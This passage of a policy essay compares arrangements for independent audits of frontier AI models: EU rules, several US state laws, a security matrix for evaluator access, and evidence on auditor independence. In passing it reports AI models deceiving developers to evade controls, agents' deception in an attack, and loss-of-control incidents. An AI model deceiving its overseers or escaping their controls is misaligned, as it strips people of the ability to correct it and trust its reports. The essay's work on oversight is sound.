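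The code, rather than the developer, sets part of the list of hazards. Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also use independent outside evaluators unless its model is as safe as one already assessed, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But the company chooses the evaluator, and the words "as appropriate" leave the evaluator's access open to dispute. The EU's AI Office receives the full report, and the public gets a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

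The AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power. If the information a company has supplied isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission then chooses both the evaluator and the questions. It will probably use this power only occasionally, and it would still have to know enough to ask for the right things.

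Illinois has gone furthest of the three US states covered in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Its new law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. Developers must also write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An audit that only checked whether a company followed its own framework would miss any hazard the company had left out of it.

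California has focused on the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to develop standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars unregistered people from conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Such rules can keep out unqualified or compromised auditors, but a registered auditor can still accept a scope that is too narrow.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outside auditor | Who sets the scope | Who sees the results |
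|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Mainly the company | A committee of its board |
| EU code of practice | The company | The code names four risks and the company adds others | The AI Office, and the public in summary |
| EU AI Act evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | Mainly the Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company, which must use an independent auditor | The law, alongside the company's own framework | The public, under rules in the law |

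California's earlier AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state but doesn't require an outside audit. Stolen weights or a loss of control count as incidents only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts; the threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

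Developers normally have 15 days to report. The threshold keeps the state from receiving too many minor reports, but it could exclude many of the warnings an auditor would most want to see. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents' deception met the last test, and the developer makes that judgement first. According to ITPro, California's attorney general counted 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control" in a November 2026 lawsuit. If few of them caused injuries, a rule based on harm would have alerted the state to few of them. Aviation regulators learned a similar lesson from the MD-11, whose bearings broke at least ten times before anyone died.

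Congress has not passed a comparable law, though the Center for Democracy and Technology lists federal bills among recent proposals for outside assessment. The White House accord and the June order are voluntary, so auditors have no fixed federal standard to hold companies to.

### Security risks of deeper access

Developers' most serious objection to these plans is that every person with access is another route for theft. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this objection in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations and elsewhere.

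A matrix pairs six types of access with seven risks and lists an indicative severity for each combination. The types range from querying a model to accessing the computers it runs on, with access to its internals and its training and evaluation data in between. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. The worst result would be someone turning the model into a weapon.

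The matrix makes the argument about secrecy more precise. A company that fears theft of its weights has good reason to refuse an evaluator a copy, but that fear doesn't justify withholding a list of past incidents. It can also let evaluators run white-box tests on the company's computers without downloading anything. Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security rules, such as giving people only the access they need for a limited time, and make the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for each measure.

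The severity ratings rest on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge a gap between publicly identified risks and those that might exist. They also left government regulators out of the study. The matrix is therefore better for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether an audit is worth the risk. That decision also depends on what the access would reveal, which Goyal and colleagues found in their experiments varies greatly with the question.

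### Too few auditors, and who pays them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, supports outside assessment in some circumstances, but only as a complement to internal work. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outsiders can't replace internal teams because those teams know their systems best. It distinguishes three uses for outsiders: confirming the developer's tests, testing its claims by other methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks.

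Only the second of these challenges the developer's choice of method. An assessor who repeats the developer's tests can find a scoring error but will probably miss a hazard that the tests were not designed to detect. The Forum would let developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, depending on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. This is efficient if the developer is right about the risks, but a developer who is wrong about them may see no need for the assessment that would correct the mistake.

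The Forum's practical objections are harder to dismiss. Few organisations can do this work well, repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and there are no common technical standards for comparing results. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make a full audit enormous. If the law required annual audits, demand could grow faster than the supply of competent auditors, and companies might then buy cheap, shallow audits. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of auditors, with accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw it.

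An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to accept a narrow scope and avoid awkward findings. METR takes no money from AI companies but still depends on their goodwill. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, finding other ways to pay for audits, standardizing contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and setting cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

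Evidence from pollution audits suggests that such changes can work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

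The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developer, and a second AI auditor might disagree with the first in good faith. But a regulator could copy most of the design by charging developers a fee, assigning accredited auditors from a pool and rechecking a sample of their work. It would also have to decide what the auditors should examine, whereas those in Gujarat already had a fixed list of pollutants to measure.
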